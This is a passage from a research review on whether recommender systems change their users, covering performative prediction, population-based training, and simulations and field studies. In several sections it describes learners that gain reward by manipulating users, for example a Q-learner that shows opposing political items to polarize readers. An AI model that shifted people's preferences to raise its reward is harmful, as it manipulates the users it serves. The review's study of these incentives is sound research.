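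Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's performance into learning, which means doing well on the current data, and steering, which means moving the data to where the model does better. Switching from A to B eventually raises the click rate by 0.3. B would lower the current user's rate from 0.5 to 0.4, but the change in the user then adds 0.4, so steering accounts for more than the whole gain.

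Stable points have been compared to echo chambers, because the data a stable model collects never show that another model would do better. A site that always shows A will find that A is the better item, and a brief trial of B will confirm this because new users click on B only 40% of the time. An A/B test lasting three visits per user would show no difference in total clicks, while a test lasting ten visits would show 40% more clicks for B. Longer tests alone can therefore lead a company to choose the policy that changes its users, even if every learner it tests is myopic.

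In the theory, D(θ) depends only on the current model, so the same model always produces the same data. But the user in the example would still like B if the service went back to showing A, so her data would also depend on what it had shown her before. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions in which the data also depend on earlier models. Dean and colleagues also point out that performative prediction describes whole populations, not individuals. A change in D(θ) could mean that users' tastes changed, that some users left, or that users reacted to a more prominent display and would return to their old habits if the display changed.

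### When does retraining settle down?

Many services retrain their models on data that earlier versions helped to produce. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. Suppose people would watch a video for 2 minutes without any promotion, and each predicted minute adds half a minute of watching. Starting from a prediction of zero, repeated retraining gives predictions of 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 minutes. They approach 4 minutes, a prediction that would be accurate because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. If each predicted minute added a minute and a half instead, the predictions would be 2, 5 and 9.5 minutes, and would keep growing.

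Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

(sensitivity × smoothness) / curvature < 1

Sensitivity is the most that the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. Smoothness limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data change. Curvature is the least that the loss curves upward around its minimum, and when it is high, a small change in the data can't move the best model far. Each round of retraining multiplies the largest possible distance from the stable point by this ratio. In the video example, the ratio is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. When influence is weak, the stable point also has nearly the lowest loss possible, so a learner has little to gain from steering its users.

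Under this condition, updating after every example and updating in batches lead to the same stable point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that frequent updates work well when the model has little influence on its data. Batch updates converge faster when its influence is larger, and they need fewer deployments but more data. So at least in this setting, a service that learns continuously is no more likely to change its users than one that retrains at intervals.

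*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining may not converge if any of the assumptions fails. The theorem doesn't cover the choice between A and B because that example has two stable points, and the theorem guarantees a single one. There may also be no stable model. In an example from Farina and Perdomo's *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise, so a model retrained on only the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Real systems can produce similar jumps. Schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and students just below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than those just above it.

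Strong influence makes stable models hard to find even where they exist. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that once the ratio is even slightly above 1, finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which computer scientists doubt can be done efficiently. Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by letting the service pick at random among all the models it has trained so far. They proved that this mixture approaches stability however people respond, provided that the learning algorithm has low regret, measured here against the best single model on the same data. In the case where retraining on the latest outcome sends the model back and forth, retraining on all the outcomes so far makes it settle near one half.

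Farina and Perdomo conclude that common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. This holds for the model, since changing it eventually brings no improvement, but the users may still change. "Always show B" is stable even though it has doubled the user's chance of clicking on B. Neither low regret nor accurate prediction rules this out. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are always achievable, however strongly they influence people, but that they are often undesirable.

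Hardt offers a more hopeful result. Retraining can converge even when the model's influence is very strong, if outcomes depend at least partly on something the model cannot influence, such as the quality of a video. To make this happen, Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions to the loss. When each predicted minute adds a minute and a half of watching time, a penalty of suitable size makes the predictions settle at 4 minutes. The true watching time is then 8 minutes, so every prediction is half the true value. The ranking of the videos still follows their quality, as long as promotion affects all of them equally.

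Anagnostides and colleagues warn that such penalties can remove the meaningful solutions. Without a penalty, however, the ranking can go wrong when some videos gain more from promotion than others. Suppose people would watch one video for 2 minutes without promotion and another for 1.5 minutes, and each predicted minute adds 0.5 minutes of viewing to the first but 0.75 to the second. By Hardt's formula, retraining without a penalty settles at predictions of 4 minutes for the first video and 6 for the second. The platform then ranks the less appealing video higher because its viewers are easier to influence, even though training never rewarded the model for influencing them. With the same penalty as before, the predictions are 1.33 and 1.2 minutes, so the more appealing video ranks first. To choose a penalty, a platform needs to know how strongly its predictions affect viewing. Hardt shows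 how to work this out from three successive models, but the method fails if people's responses are also changing for other reasons.

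## Can a learner that counts only the next click still come to change its users?

A myopic learner can change its users by accident, but its own training never credits it with the later clicks that the change brings. Engineers usually adjust learners' settings, compare versions and keep the ones that do best. An outer loop is a slower process of this kind that selects or tunes learners by their performance over some period. It can favour learners that improved their own later results, even if each learner trains only on the next click. Krueger and colleagues looked for this effect in two very small test environments and a toy news service.

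### Population-based training

Their main outer loop was population-based training, a method for tuning neural networks. It runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After every interval of T steps, it does three things:

1. It measures each learner's performance.
2. It overwrites the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth.
3. It makes small random changes to every learner's settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.

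Many tuning methods choose only the settings, but population-based training also copies the weights. A behavior that one learner acquired by chance can therefore spread through the population even if ordinary training works against it. Population-based training also selects many times within a single training run. Krueger and colleagues point out that these two features give it more control over the result than most outer loops have.

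### A prediction test

In the first test, the learner guesses two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, on each round, and its loss is its squared error. Both numbers have an average of zero, so zero is the best guess for each. The first has a variance of σ² when a hidden state s is 1 and is always zero when s is 0. The second always has a variance of 1.

The learner controls the hidden state s through its previous guess. If it guesses more than 0.5 for y₂, s is 0 on the next round, and otherwise s is 1. The learner can therefore make y₁ easier to predict by deliberately guessing y₂ badly.

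Suppose σ² is 1. A learner that always guesses zero has an average squared error of 1 on each number, or 2 per round. Guessing just above 0.5 for y₂ raises the error on y₂ to about 1.25 but removes the error on y₁ from the next round, so the total per round falls to about 1.25. A recommender would do something similar if it made a poor recommendation today to make the user more predictable tomorrow. A learner fails the test to the extent that it guesses above 0.5 for y₂.

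### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

In the second test, the learner either cooperates or defects on each round, and its reward depends on that choice and on its choice in the round before.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects earns −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because it means giving up reward now to improve the situation the learner will face later, as a planner does when it shows a user an item she doesn't yet like.

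The learner has a single parameter, which sets its probability of defecting. It trains with REINFORCE, the method YouTube used, but without crediting actions for later rewards.

Without an outer loop, the learners almost always passed both tests. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, the learners often failed, especially when the population was large and the interval between selection steps was short. The outer loop didn't change the rewards or make individual learners less myopic, so it had revealed an incentive that was already present but that learners rarely acted on in ordinary training.

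### Why selection undoes myopia

One explanation is that the outer loop works on a longer timescale. Over ten rounds following a cooperative choice, a learner that always defects earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 nine times, a total of −4. One that always cooperates earns 0. Selection on total reward therefore favours cooperation, although defecting earns more on any single round. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to increase total reward over T rounds. The learners came to cooperate only when T was greater than 1.

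Timescale can't be the whole explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1, and in both tests it scored each learner only on the last step of the interval. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the training picks up a correlation between a learner's present and past choices. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous round too, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector tends to earn −1/2. The cooperator would earn more on this round by defecting, but the outer loop compares learners with each other, not the two choices open to one learner.

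The paper illustrates this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. On the next round, the original defector earns −1/2 because its own last choice was to defect, while the copy earns 1/2 because the last choice in the environment it took over was to cooperate. If both keep defecting, both earn −1/2 the round after. The three remaining cooperators then have the highest reward, so the outer loop starts copying them over the defectors. By the reward table, all five are cooperating again within a few rounds.

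The same correlation can mislead a single learner with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested a form of Q-learning that averages the immediate reward for each choice and picks the choice with the higher average, except on 10% of rounds, when it picks at random. If past and present choices were unrelated, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But it usually repeats its last choice, so the averages come mostly from cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −1/2.

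In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating on 80 to 90% of rounds. Its average rewards for cooperating and defecting stayed almost equal, at about −0.07. Judging by the reward table, this is probably because a random defection after a cooperative round earns 1/2 and raises the average for defecting. The learner then defects several times in a row, earns −1/2 for each defection after the first, and goes back to cooperating.

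Over 30 runs, 10 learners mostly cooperated, and the habit persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 rounds. To get this result, Krueger and colleagues gave each learner one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and began the run as if it had just cooperated. Without this start, the learners always learned to defect. The result shows that removing credit for later rewards doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little reason to think that such failures are common.

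The tests compare training methods, not finished models. A later post by one of the same researchers, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, proposes testing language models with the prisoner's dilemma but reports no results. It recommends training the model on the game with myopic rewards, because a failure would be hard to interpret if a prompt merely described the goal.

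### A toy news recommender

The third environment is a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each step works as follows:

1. The program draws a user, more often from types with high loyalty to the service.
2. A small neural network, trained to predict clicks, chooses the type of article for the top position.
3. The user clicks on an article, with probabilities that depend on the interests of her type.
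4. Her type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article.
5. Her type's interest in the topic of the top article rises slightly, whether or not she clicked on it. The program then rescales that type's interests, so the others fall.

Krueger and colleagues built the changes in audience and interests into the rules of their simulation, so any recommender in it changes its users. The experiment could show only whether an outer loop makes the recommender change them faster or further. They used 20 learners, which all started with identical users. The outer loop was population-based training, applied every ten steps to select for accurate click predictions. They ran 20 trials and paired each with a run that had the same random seed but no outer loop.

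With the outer loop, accuracy improved sooner, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

Better accuracy could produce some of this drift by itself, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people their favourite topic, and in this world each showing strengthens the interest. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared learners at equal levels of accuracy. Learners under the outer loop caused less drift than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. They interpret this to mean that only fairly strong learners can act on the incentive. But time may also matter, because learners under the outer loop reached each level of accuracy sooner. Their users had had less time to change at low accuracy, and the learners may have stayed at high accuracy longer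 while their users went on changing.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, provide better evidence that selection was partly responsible. They ran a slightly modified version of the simulation with 100 random seeds. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. They then changed how the outer loop scored the learners, for example by calculating each score as if users still had their original preferences. This reduced the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. At least some of the extra drift therefore came from rewarding learners for the changes they had made, though much of the rest followed from the rules of the simulation.

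The size of the effect also depends on those rules. The pattern held only when the service started with a fairly even mix of users and loyalty changed faster than interests. No real users took part, so the simulation can't show whether recommendations change people or how quickly.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again with a method they call context swapping. With N learners and N copies of the environment, each learner moves to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next step for the learner that replaces it, and gains nothing itself. Because population-based training ranks learners against one another, helping another learner also makes the cooperator less likely to survive. If there are more copies than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

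Context swapping reduced failures almost to the level of plain learners in both small tests, and no Q-learner cooperated most of the time. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news recommender, swapping learners between copies had no significant effect on drift when combined with population-based training, and it mainly slowed learning when used without it. In the small tests, all the copies follow the same simple rules, but users in different copies of the news service become less alike over time, so a recommendation that suits readers in one copy may not suit readers in another.

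Farquhar and colleagues found that swapping learners between groups of users reduced drift early on, because it slowed learning, but increased it later. Swapping kept the learners from fitting any one group too closely, which eventually made their recommendations more accurate, and greater accuracy caused more drift. The researchers also note that swapping only weakens the incentive to change users, since every learner eventually returns to users it has already influenced.

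### Training on longer outcomes

A recommender can also become less myopic without a population of competing learners. Some services train a model to predict a longer outcome than the next click, such as total viewing time in a session, and then show the item with the highest prediction. YouTube did this in 2016, according to Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Such a system picks one item at a time and never plans a sequence of recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that it still approaches the policy a planner would choose for the same outcome, if the service keeps retraining the model on new data and the predictions are accurate enough.

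In the earlier example with two items, the chance of a click stays at 0.5 for A, while for B it starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.1 with each showing. Suppose the model predicts clicks over four visits, the current one and the next three, and takes each user's current chance of clicking on B as an input. At first the service shows only A, apart from rare random showings of B.

- The first retrained model shows B only to users whose chance has already reached 0.6 through random showings. One B followed by three As gives them 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1 clicks, against 2.0 for four As.
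- The second model trains on data in which those users go on seeing B. For a user at 0.5, B now leads to 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.6 clicks, so the service shows it to her too.
- For a new user at 0.4, the third model predicts 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 2.2 clicks from B and 2.0 from A. The service shows her B immediately, although A is more likely to get the next click.

The service's incentive to invest in changing its users came from the four-visit outcome, though nobody programmed it to do so. Each round of retraining carried that incentive one step further back. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a system may be the longest period its metrics cover. They add that accurate predictions are hard to get, that users change for other reasons, and that real services filter and reorder the results. Nobody has yet measured how much these complications weaken the effect.

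In another of their examples, a learner that counts only the next click favours misleading headlines. Training reinforces these headlines because they get more clicks at first, but they also make readers lose trust in the service, a side effect that lowers later reward. A longer horizon would discourage this kind of influence, though it can encourage other kinds.

### A/B tests as an outer loop

A company that keeps whichever version wins its A/B tests may also be acting as an outer loop. For recommenders, this is an inference from the simulations, none of which included a company's testing process. A post about chatbots, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, makes a similar argument. It compares releasing an update only if user retention improves with taking a REINFORCE step whose reward is 1 for an improvement and 0 otherwise. The comparison is reasonable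 for selection, but REINFORCE uses the reward to calculate how to change the weights, whereas a company uses an A/B test only to accept or reject a change it has already made.

This makes A/B testing a much weaker outer loop than population-based training. *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice* (2024) argues that A/B tests reduce everything users saw and did to a few totals, which give no direct way to find a better policy. In the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, the outer loop made 200 rounds of selection among its learners, while a company that ran one two-week test after another would choose between two versions only 26 times a year. A large company may run many tests at once, but the small environments produced failures only with large populations and frequent selection.

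If a version of a recommender changes its users, a longer test gives it more time to benefit from those changes. A company can also keep measuring results after the test ends. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a one-week test at Spotify in which versions were judged by listening over 60 days. A version could therefore win because of habits that began during that week. Those habits might be welcome, since people may still be listening after two months because they like the show. The test would favour a version that gave people a taste for the show just as much as one that found people who already had it.

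It also matters whether the versions share users. In the test described in *Impatient Bandits* (2025), each user stayed with one version throughout, so a version that creates a habit is also credited with the later reward, as a learner is without context swapping. If the company reassigned users on each visit, rival versions would share that reward. Selection would then do less to favour versions that change users, but the company could no longer tell which version had a lasting effect, good or bad.

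After a test, the winner usually serves everyone, so both versions in the next test start with users whom the previous winner may have changed. Neither version gains an advantage by having caused the change, but one that resembles the previous winner may still do better. If the previous winner showed B and users came to like it, a new version that shows B will beat one that shows A, even if A would have suited them better at the start.

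Tests can also select for a change in who uses the service. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models a service that users join and leave. In that model, better recommendations always bring more users in the long run, but during a test, the average quality of recommendations and the rate at which users leave can favor different versions. This could happen, for example, if the better version keeps some dissatisfied users who would otherwise have left, and they lower its average. A company that chose by average quality would then reject the version that kept more people.

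An audience can change without any such selection. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) analyses several services that each retrain on their current users, while people move between them according to how well each one serves them. Different groups can end up with different services even though none of the services takes future moves into account when it retrains. A narrower audience is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an outer loop rewarded a recommender for driving people away.

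## Do recommenders that plan ahead learn to shift preferences?

A recommender that trains on reward summed over many steps has a direct incentive to change its users if changed users bring in more reward later. Q-learning, a common method of this kind, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the system shows item a to a user in state s. After each recommendation, it moves that estimate towards

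r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the user's state after the recommendation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any item the system could show next. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future reward gets. If γ is 0, the second term disappears and the learner is myopic. If γ is close to 1, an item gets a higher estimate when it leaves the user in a state that leads to more reward, whether she has discovered a good series or her opinions have hardened.

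### The causal route to later reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans describe this incentive with a causal diagram, in which arrows connect each variable to the variables it can affect. The recommender's state is its record of what it has shown and what the user has clicked. A separate variable represents the interests that this record misses, such as Alice's and Bob's different reasons for making the same clicks. The diagram then contains this route:

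today's item → tomorrow's interests → tomorrow's click → tomorrow's reward

Changing a user's interests can affect only later rewards, because she responds to today's item with the interests she already has. User tampering relies on such changes, so it can benefit only a learner that counts later reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that no practical redesign of the recommender's state can easily remove the route from recommendations to user preferences. This is persuasive, since what people read can clearly affect what they want to read next. But an arrow in a causal diagram means only that an effect is possible. The effect could be negligible, and it could be good or bad for the user.

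### Simulated readers of political news

To test whether a recommender would learn to shift users' preferences, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a service that makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user. Each item is left-wing, centrist or right-wing, and the recommender gets a reward of 1 for each click. There are five types of user. A strongly left-wing user, for example, initially clicks on 40% of left-wing items and 10% of the others.

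The designers built in one way for the service to change users. Each time it shows a left-wing user a right-wing item, her chance of clicking on left-wing items rises by 1% to 10% of its current value (5.5% on average), up to a ceiling of 0.75. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research suggesting that people who see a lot of political content from the other side often become more polarized.

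They used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges to the best available policy, with a discount factor of 0.999. For left-wing users, the learned policy had three phases:

1. For about the first quarter of the session, it tested the user's reactions to centrist and left-wing items.
2. For about the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing items, although she seldom clicked on them.
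3. For the rest of the session, it showed mostly left-wing items, which she now clicked on more often.

The policy did the reverse for right-wing users. The same phases appeared with users whose preferences had not appeared in training. For centrists, whom the rule could not polarize, the policy showed items roughly in proportion to their initial preferences. The middle phase therefore appeared only where it could increase the reward, which is good evidence that training had reinforced the policy for shifting users' preferences.

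Kasirzadeh and Evans don't state how much reward the tactic added, but it can be roughly calculated for a strongly left-wing user from the rules of the simulation. They report that a crude baseline earned a similar amount of reward. The baseline made ten random recommendations, then recommended only the type of item with the most clicks per showing.

| Policy over 30 recommendations | Expected clicks |
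|---|---|
| User already known: 30 left-wing items | 12.0 |
| User already known: 8 right-wing items, then 22 left-wing | 14.3 |
| 7 test items, then 23 left-wing | 11.0 |
| 7 test items, 8 right-wing, then 15 left-wing | 11.8 |
| 10 random items, then 20 left-wing | 11.7 |

The test items here are half left-wing and half centrist, and the last row assumes that the baseline always identifies the user correctly. Polarizing the user would bring in 19% more clicks if the service had already identified her, and about 7% more if it had to test her first. The baseline does nearly as well partly because about a third of its random items are right-wing, so it also polarizes her somewhat.

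Kasirzadeh and Evans found that repeated training runs led to the same tactic even though a less manipulative policy earned similar reward, which they consider worrying. But their method converges to the best policy even when that policy is only slightly better, so the repetition shows that a small gain in reward can be enough to produce the tactic, not that there is any special tendency to manipulate.

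The result also depends on simulated users whom the designers made malleable. Opposing items always polarize these users, the effect never fades, and nobody leaves the service in annoyance. The simulation shows that a learner can find the tactic where it exists, but not that real readers would respond this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their environment is highly abstract.

### When changed users are worth no more

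Another simulation, with different rules, produced much less manipulation. In Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, each simulated user has a political belief between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right). Items close to a user's belief pull it towards them, and distant items tend to push it away. Users who see too many unappealing items may leave. The learner was a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate Q. It earned a point for each click and lost one if the user left.

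This learner changed users' beliefs only a little on average, but those beliefs clustered around two values. Users clicked on 60% of its recommendations, compared with 61% for a simple baseline that sampled each user's tastes and then showed their favourite category.

Sparr then trained a second network with rewards only for clicks on far-left and far-right items. It moved users' beliefs strongly towards the extremes, which shows that they could be shifted, but its overall click rate was 59%, so polarizing users brought no extra clicks. In this simulation, the chance of a click depends on how close an item is to the user's belief. An extremist is therefore no more likely to click on a matching item than a moderate is, whereas in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, polarized users click more.

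Influence over users was therefore not enough to make tampering increase the recommender's reward. However, Sparr's result is weaker evidence about the best policy, because a deep Q-network, unlike the simpler method, is not guaranteed to find it.

### Learning how preferences change

In both simulations, the designers wrote the rules by which users change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to learn such rules from records of past use, so that a company could estimate a recommender's effect on preferences before releasing it. Their method has four steps:

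1. A neural network reads the lists of items that a user has seen and what she picked from each. It outputs a set of probabilities for her current preferences.
2. An assumed choice rule converts those preferences into the chance that she will pick each item on the next list.
3. Training adjusts the network to make the picks that users actually made more likely.
4. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program lets it produce a list, draws a simulated pick, adds both to the user's history and repeats the process.

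The choice rule is necessary because records contain picks, not preferences, and different preferences can lead to the same picks. Under the rule, the chance of picking an item is proportional to

(the item's share of the list) × e^(β × match)

where the match is how well the item suits the user, and β is how consistently she picks what she likes. When β is 0, she picks at random.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could compare the estimates with true preferences only in simulation. They represented each preference and each item as a point on a circle. The match between a preference and an item is 1 if the two points coincide, 0 if they are a quarter-circle apart and −1 if they are opposite. Engagement is the sum of the matches over ten picks, so it can't exceed 10.

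The simulated users follow an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. The users drift towards tastes they expect to be easy to satisfy, judging by what their feed contains now, so a feed full of one topic draws them towards that topic. The simulation also makes users in one region of the circle much more consistent in their choices. Consistent users pick well-matched items more often, so a recommender can raise engagement by moving people into that region.

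The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each. It predicted preferences almost as accurately as a calculation that used the true rules, even when the choice rule was somewhat wrong. It also forecast fairly accurately how preferences would change under a random recommender, although none of its training data came from exactly that recommender.

These data were unusually informative, however. Half the histories came from a recommender that picked lists at random, and the other half from one that offered an even mix of content 80% of the time. Most services instead choose items they expect people to like, so if a user sees more cycling videos as her interest in cycling grows, it is hard to tell which caused the other. Carroll and colleagues hope that the variety of recommenders a real service has used would help, but they did not test the method on real users.

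### Safe shifts and what they cost

The researchers then compared a myopic recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning on reward over the whole session. Both moved users towards the region where they choose consistently, but the long-horizon recommender moved them further.

To judge such changes, Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", which are changes in preferences that they trust not to be especially harmful. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start, and in the other, preferences change as they would have under a random recommender, which stands in for having no recommender. The researchers then assess how well the items a user picked would have suited her if her preferences had followed each path.

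They also trained recommenders to maximize the sum of all three scores, weighted equally. This penalizes a recommender whose items suit only what the user has come to prefer.

| Recommender | Match with actual preferences | Match with initial preferences | Match with preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
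| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead increased engagement by 31%. But by the end of training, this engagement came from items that, on average, did not suit users' initial preferences at all.

The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell by 30% from the unpenalized long-horizon figure, to below that of the ordinary myopic recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe engagement as slightly lower, but a company that adopted long-horizon training to increase engagement would lose the whole gain. The weights are adjustable, and a lighter penalty might reduce engagement less, though it would presumably also allow larger shifts.

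The other two scores improved partly by definition, because the researchers trained the penalized recommenders on the same scores they used to judge them. Higher scores also don't necessarily mean that users are better off. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender has moved away from her initial preferences, and a random feed might never have led her to it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the penalty will discourage some harmless changes, but present it as a cautious default when nobody knows which changes are good.

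A real company could not observe the true preferences behind these figures, so it would have to rely on the learned model. When the researchers trained recommenders entirely on simulated users drawn from that model, the penalty still worked, though it reduced engagement by 14%. The model also correctly ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, but it badly underestimated the shifts that the unpenalized one caused. It estimated that recommender's two safe-shift scores at 1.28 and 2.05, when the true values were −0.08 and −1.09.

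As with the political simulation, these results apply only if users respond as the designers assumed. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and that not every real setting will do so. They add that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### How closely do YouTube's systems fit?

A recommender gains from shifting a user's preferences only if it plans far enough ahead for later clicks to make up for the ones it loses at first. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, showing a strongly left-wing user one right-wing item loses 0.3 clicks and adds 0.022 clicks to each left-wing item shown afterwards, so it takes about 14 left-wing items to make up the loss. If the right-wing item raised later clicks by a tenth as much, it would take about 136.

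The YouTube recommender that Chen and colleagues described had a horizon of 4 to 10 hours, in which a heavy user could see far more than 15 recommendations. That was long enough to capture an effect as fast as the simulated one, but not slower changes in taste.

That recommender also only nominated videos for another model to rank. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes work at YouTube from about the same time, when the existing ranking used only each video's predicted immediate engagement. A video that would increase engagement only later, by changing the viewer's preferences, would probably have ranked low even if the long-horizon model had nominated it.

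The 2019 model, SlateQ, comes closer to the simulations because the ranking itself accounted for future engagement. SlateQ predicted a video's long-term value by adding its immediate engagement to the expected value of the user's next visit to the home page. It counted engagement over several days, though the paper doesn't disclose how many, and gave less weight to visits that came after a longer gap. In a three-week live trial on a small fraction of users, SlateQ consistently produced sessions with more engagement time than the myopic ranking.

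The trial is good evidence that planning ahead can increase engagement on a real service. But engagement figures can't show whether SlateQ found videos that led naturally to others, encouraged people to come back, or changed their tastes.

The SlateQ team also ran a simulation in which changing users' interests was one of the intended benefits. The simulated users become more or less interested in a topic after watching a video about it, and good videos make their sessions last longer. A planner can therefore increase engagement by moving users' interests towards topics with better videos. The best long-horizon policy produced about 5% more engagement than the myopic one, and users watched better videos. Some of this gain required no change in interests, since a good video lengthens the session by itself. The planner has the same incentive to influence users as in the political simulation,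 where it led to polarization, but here the change that most increases engagement is also good for the user.

Some newer systems also plan over short periods. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning framework for very large services, designed to improve satisfaction within a single session. It also warns that moving an existing service from ordinary prediction to reinforcement learning is expensive and risky. A system that plans over one session could still gain from changing someone's mood or attention during that session.

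### Do newer simulated users change realistically?

Some recent simulations use language models to play the users, and their designers have compared them with real data. *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) gave each of 1,000 simulated users a personality inferred from a real person's ratings, along with a memory of past recommendations. The simulated users had to tell which films their human counterparts had rated, from a list where half had been rated, and were right 79% of the time. In 55 real A/B tests of food recommendations, SimUSER's predictions of how many pages people would visit correlated more closely with the results than two earlier simulators' predictions did.

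This is useful evidence that the simulated users browse and choose somewhat as people do. Their memories also let earlier recommendations affect later choices. But the comparisons don't test whether the simulated users' tastes change as real people's do. A simulator whose users had fixed tastes could still predict which films people had rated and which version of a service would win an A/B test.

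*Mirroring Users* (2025) models choices more directly, by training a language model to predict which item a person will pick from a list, given her profile and history. The trained model could replace the assumed choice rule in a simulation like that of Carroll and colleagues, but predicting choices at one moment isn't enough to predict how a recommendation will change later ones.

When simulations include longer-term effects, the designers may have added those effects themselves. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) builds simulated users from two sets of real viewing records and allows up to 20 interactions per session. It adds a penalty for repetitive content to represent boredom that makes people leave early. That assumption is reasonable, but a planner that learns to offer more variety in this simulation is responding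 to the designers' penalty, even though the underlying data are real.

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) tests more directly how its simulated users respond to a changed history. The researchers took users who strongly liked a category, changed their past ratings in it from five stars to one, and found that the predicted engagement changed accordingly. They then let recommenders interact with the simulated users for ten turns. The rating test shows that the model uses a person's history, but editing that history is different from showing someone a recommendation. A real person with one-star ratings may have disliked the category all along, so the model could pass the test by distinguishing people who like a category from people who don't, without predicting how anyone's preferences would change. The researchers describe the model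 as a stand-in for reward, "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior".

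## Do recommendations alter the clicks and ratings that people give later?

Simulated users change because a designer or a model makes them change. Field experiments can show whether real people's feedback changes too, but often not why. Someone may click on fewer adverts because she has stopped looking at them, expects them to be useless, has lost the habit of visiting the site, or no longer wants the products. Only the last of these is a change in her tastes, but the log shows the same missing clicks in every case.

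### Advertisement blindness at Google

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how they measured whether the adverts people had seen beside Google's search results made them more or less inclined to click on later ones. They call an increase in this inclination "sightedness" and a decrease "blindness".

An ordinary A/B test can't easily measure this. If one group sees more adverts than another, their clicks differ immediately because they are looking at different pages. A learned change in behaviour is often much smaller than this immediate difference, so a seasonal swing can hide it. Hohnhold and colleagues tried to remove such swings with statistical models and found it practically impossible, so they changed the experiment instead:

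1. They randomly assigned web browsers, which Google told apart by their cookies, to different advertising treatments, usually for about three months.
2. They then gave both groups identical treatment. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the groups had seen before.

This gives a result only at the end. To track the change as it happened, the team also drew a fresh random set of browsers each day from a large pool that normally saw the standard adverts, and gave them the new treatment for that day only. Suppose the fresh browsers click on 100 of every 10,000 adverts, while browsers with months of exposure click on 95. Both groups get the same treatment on the same day, so past exposure has reduced the click rate by 5%.

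Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. After each change, people's readiness to click on adverts moved gradually to a new level, at roughly the same rate in all ten cases. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes both decreases in readiness to click ("blindness") and increases ("sightedness") to the quality of the adverts people had previously viewed or clicked, judged by their relevance and by the quality of the pages they led to.

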